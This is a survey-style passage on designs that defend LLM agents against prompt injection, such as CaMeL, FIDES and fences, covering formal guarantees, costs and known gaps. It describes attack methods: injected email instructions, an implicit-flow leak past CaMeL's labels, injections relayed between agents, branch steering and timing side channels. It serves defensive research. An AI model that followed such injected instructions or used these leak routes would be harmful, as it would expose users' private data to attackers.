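Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The plan looks roughly like this:

```
message = latest_email()
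address = ask_quarantined("Bob's address?", message)
send(to=address, text="We meet tomorrow")
```

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and gives the stranger's address as Bob's. The instruction fails because no line of the plan forwards the inbox and the quarantined model can't send anything. The quarantined model may well return the false address, but that address is labelled "untrusted" because it came from the email. The policy allows emails only to trusted recipients, so the interpreter stops and prompts the user.

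CaMeL would ask the same question if the email were genuine and Bob had a new address, so its protection doesn't depend on detecting the attack.

The fixed plan alone stops many attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined 144 pairs of a task and an attack from the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The exceptions are tasks that leave the plan open. When a user asked the agent to read a file and do exactly what it said, CaMeL sometimes wrote a plan with a line for every tool, and the file's contents determined which ones ran. With the policies switched off, an attacker could then use a hostile file to select the tools.

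### Non-interference

The formal property behind these designs is non-interference. Run the system A twice with the same request but different untrusted material. Everything the system labels as trusted must come out the same both times:

> if x and x′ differ only in untrusted data, then A(x) and A(x′) agree on everything trusted.

The same idea protects secrets. If two runs differ only in the user's private data, an outsider must see the same thing in both.

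Language models produce random outputs, so Garby and colleagues prove a probabilistic version of the guarantee. Trusted results must be equally likely in both cases, except that untrusted data may affect whether the program finishes. They prove this for every program in a small language for building agents, including agents that write and run their own code, as long as the program never relabels untrusted data as trusted. The proof, which they checked in Lean, makes no assumption about how the model behaves, so it would hold even if the model obeyed every instruction it read.

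Strict non-interference rules out many useful agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that answers anyone's meeting request with the user's free times. Non-interference forbids this because an outsider learns something about a private calendar, even though the user wanted the assistant to share it. Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and controls but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals only what the attacker could also have learned from the imaginary one. By this definition, an injection that makes the assistant send the user's free times is harmless, since an honest request would have worked too, but one that makes it send a password reset code causes a leak.

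Dongol proves that a simple rule, called a fence, is enough for this kind of security. The first time the agent reads anything untrusted, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could call. The theorem assumes that the plan is fixed in advance, that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call, and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection. If the agent instead reads a hostile email and raises the fence only just before opening a secret file, an injection can send out any secrets already in the agent's memory.

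An agent behind a fence can't reply to an email after reading it. Under Dongol's definition, this isn't a fault, because the imaginary agent has lost the same tools. A control program that blocks every action easily meets the definition, so usefulness needs a separate measurement.

### What the protection costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's published results, in which the system completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

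Garby and colleagues got much worse results for CaMeL when they reran it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. The table shows the share of attack-free runs in which the agent completed the task. Randori is their own agent, written in their verified language.

| Agent | Policy checks | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL | on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori | on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

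With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, but turning on the policies clearly lowered CaMeL's score a lot. Randori avoids much of this loss through endorsement, where its plan can declare a particular piece of untrusted data trusted. The plan does this before Randori reads anything from outside, so an attacker can't ask for an endorsement. However, each endorsement removes protection against the data it covers. Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and both failures involved endorsed data. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different bill.

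Protected agents seem less useful partly because of how researchers score them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that a protected agent usually gets no credit for a task if a person would have to approve one of its steps, while the unprotected agent may do anything without asking. Real products often ask before every action that matters. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without any approvals. An ordinary agent that had to ask before each such action finished 24.3% of the tasks this way, using OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model.

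For FIDES, a Microsoft design, the figure was 50.1%. FIDES also labels data and hides untrusted text from the planner, but it plans one step at a time. The planner may choose to look at a hidden text, and from then on it needs approval for any action that the policy reserves for trusted decisions. Kolluri and colleagues raised the figure to 59.1% by telling the planner the policies so that it could look for plans that complied. Their agent can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. This counts as human help, so it doesn't raise the figure for unaided work, but it can reduce the number of approvals. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced FIDES as part of the company's Agent Framework.

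Stronger models seem to cope better with a fixed plan. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on 112 professional tasks with and without CaMeL, leaving the policies off. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Another group of designs relies on compilers. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes programs in Haskell, whose type system records what a program may do to the outside world. If a research assistant may add only entries from a particular database to a bibliography, the compiler rejects any program that could add an invented one. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) does something similar with Scala. These agents can look at results before deciding what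 to do next, which CaMeL's planner can't. Strict policies reduce task completion here too. Garby and colleagues report that on 21 workplace-messaging tasks, the Haskell design completed 15 without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL with policies completed 7.

### Is the policy right?

A proof that the system obeys its policy is only as useful as the policy. *SPA* (2026) notes that when each tool has its own hand-written rules, the guarantee depends on every rule being correct and none missing. Willison worries about asking ordinary users to write and maintain such rules, and about people who approve everything because the system asks too often.

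CaMeL's policies also apply to one action at a time, so there is no natural way to write a rule such as requiring an agent to close every security ticket it opens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that translates the whole plan into a finite-state machine and checks every path through it before the first action. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives it as a counterexample and tries again. The translation doesn't track how often a loop runs, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

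### Is the code right?

Tracking labels correctly is harder than it looks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can leak a secret through a pattern that computer scientists have known since the 1970s. Here is a version in which the bank balance is secret:

```
a = True
b = True
if balance > 1000: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send(to=outsider, text="hello")
```

If the balance is high, the third line changes a, and CaMeL labels a as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so b stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, a stays true and public, the fourth line sets b to false, and no email is sent. The outsider can therefore tell whether the balance is above 1,000, even though CaMeL found only public labels when it checked the email. CaMeL misses the leak because it updates a label only when a line runs, and here the secret is revealed by a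 line that doesn't run.

An attacker who controls only an email can't write this program, because the plan comes from the user's request. The leak would occur only if the planner happened to produce such a pattern. The example still shows that CaMeL's label tracking is unsound, and CaMeL has no proof that would have revealed the flaw. The language designed by Garby and colleagues rules out such leaks, and their proof covers the interpreter that runs their agents. Developers who use it still have to label incoming data correctly and put a check in front of every dangerous tool.

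### Are the labels right?

All these designs assume that the user's words are trustworthy. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user can be tricked into pasting in hostile text, which then counts as trusted. They also report that in FIDES, unlabelled data is trusted by default.

Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL. The first fetched job applications from a database, the second summarised them, and the third sent out the summary. An instruction hidden in the database couldn't affect the first two, but the second agent put the summary into its instructions to the third. The third agent treated those instructions as coming from its user, and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The team as a whole had no guarantee, even though each agent kept its own. Certified filters have a similar problem when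 one layer rewrites the text that another reads.

The repair gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to the data. In tests on five models, with 949 attacked tasks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with the repair. The attacks were weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection. The repaired interpreter's design is a better reason for confidence than these results, because it never allows outside text into an instruction.

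### Harm that needs no forbidden action

Even if the policy, code and labels are correct, an attacker can put false content into a permitted field. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, a hostile page can make the summary misleading, and showing that summary to the user breaks no rule. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly do not address this problem.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but a click at a given position on the screen might close a window or delete a file. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for many situations in advance. The average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of the best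 commercial models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan but could influence which branch the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to click on the advertisement, because the plan included closing cookie notices. The defence in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) limits the websites and tools available in each branch and asks the user for any critical value that no authorised source can supply.

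Side channels are another gap. Dongol describes an agent that may send one reply, and only in the exact words the user has approved. An injection tells it to send a private value instead. If the value differs from the approved reply, the control program blocks it and the agent sends the reply later, as planned. If the two are identical, the message goes out one step early. The attacker receives the same text either way, but its timing reveals whether the private value matches the reply. Dongol proves that this agent is secure if the attacker sees only messages, but not if the attacker also sees when they arrive.

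Few researchers have tested these designs against adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues tried a single adaptive attack on Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions, using a small open model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. But that attack was written by hand and was probably weak. Progent also lets a language model write some of its permissions, so its protection depends partly on how well that model writes them. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

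### When the user is the attacker

These guarantees do not solve the problem of jailbreaks, which Kolluri and colleagues place outside their threat model because of the system's design. In a jailbreak, the harmful request comes from the user, whose words are labelled "trusted", so the interpreter treats the resulting plan as legitimate. The harm is usually the response itself, and the system's only action is to show text to the person who asked for it.

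The original problem returns if a developer labels the user as untrusted and treats showing a text as an action that needs permission. The policy would then have to define which texts are harmful, and enforcing it would require recognising harmful content in every disguise.

Labels can still protect some information from a hostile user, as long as it is stored outside the model. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. In the scheme that Kolluri and colleagues describe, only Ben and Carla may read anything derived from both. If a program enforces this rule before displaying responses, Ana won't see that material, however she words her request. Dangerous knowledge that a model learned in training has no such label. It is spread through the same parameters as everything else the model learned, so any response might draw on it.

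An agent's actions can be certified against all texts, including those its own user writes, if the policy doesn't depend on trusting the user. For example, an agent with no tool for deleting files can't delete one through its tools, whoever asks. There is no comparable certificate for the content of free-form answers.

### Restricting the answers

The remaining option is to limit what the system can output. Zhou and colleagues describe a calculator that uses a language model to write a program for each question. The program must return a whole number and do nothing else. If a user asks the calculator to delete the server's files and then work out a factorial, the compiler rejects any program that accesses the files. The developer can therefore offer the calculator to the public without trusting its users.

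The guarantee covers what the program does but limits only the length of the content, so a longer text could still leak over many answers. Tighter limits reduce leakage. Garby and colleagues describe an email assistant that may take only a category from a fixed list from an untrusted message. With eight categories, an attacker who controls the whole message can convey three bits and can't insert any words of their own.

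If the system may only choose among answers that people have approved, a jailbreak can at worst make it choose the wrong one. That could work for a service that sorts complaints or gives out opening hours, but not for one that drafts letters or fixes programs, because nobody can approve those answers before the user asks for them. Securing agents also limits what they can do, though less severely. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a collection of secure designs whose designers acknowledge that they work by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.
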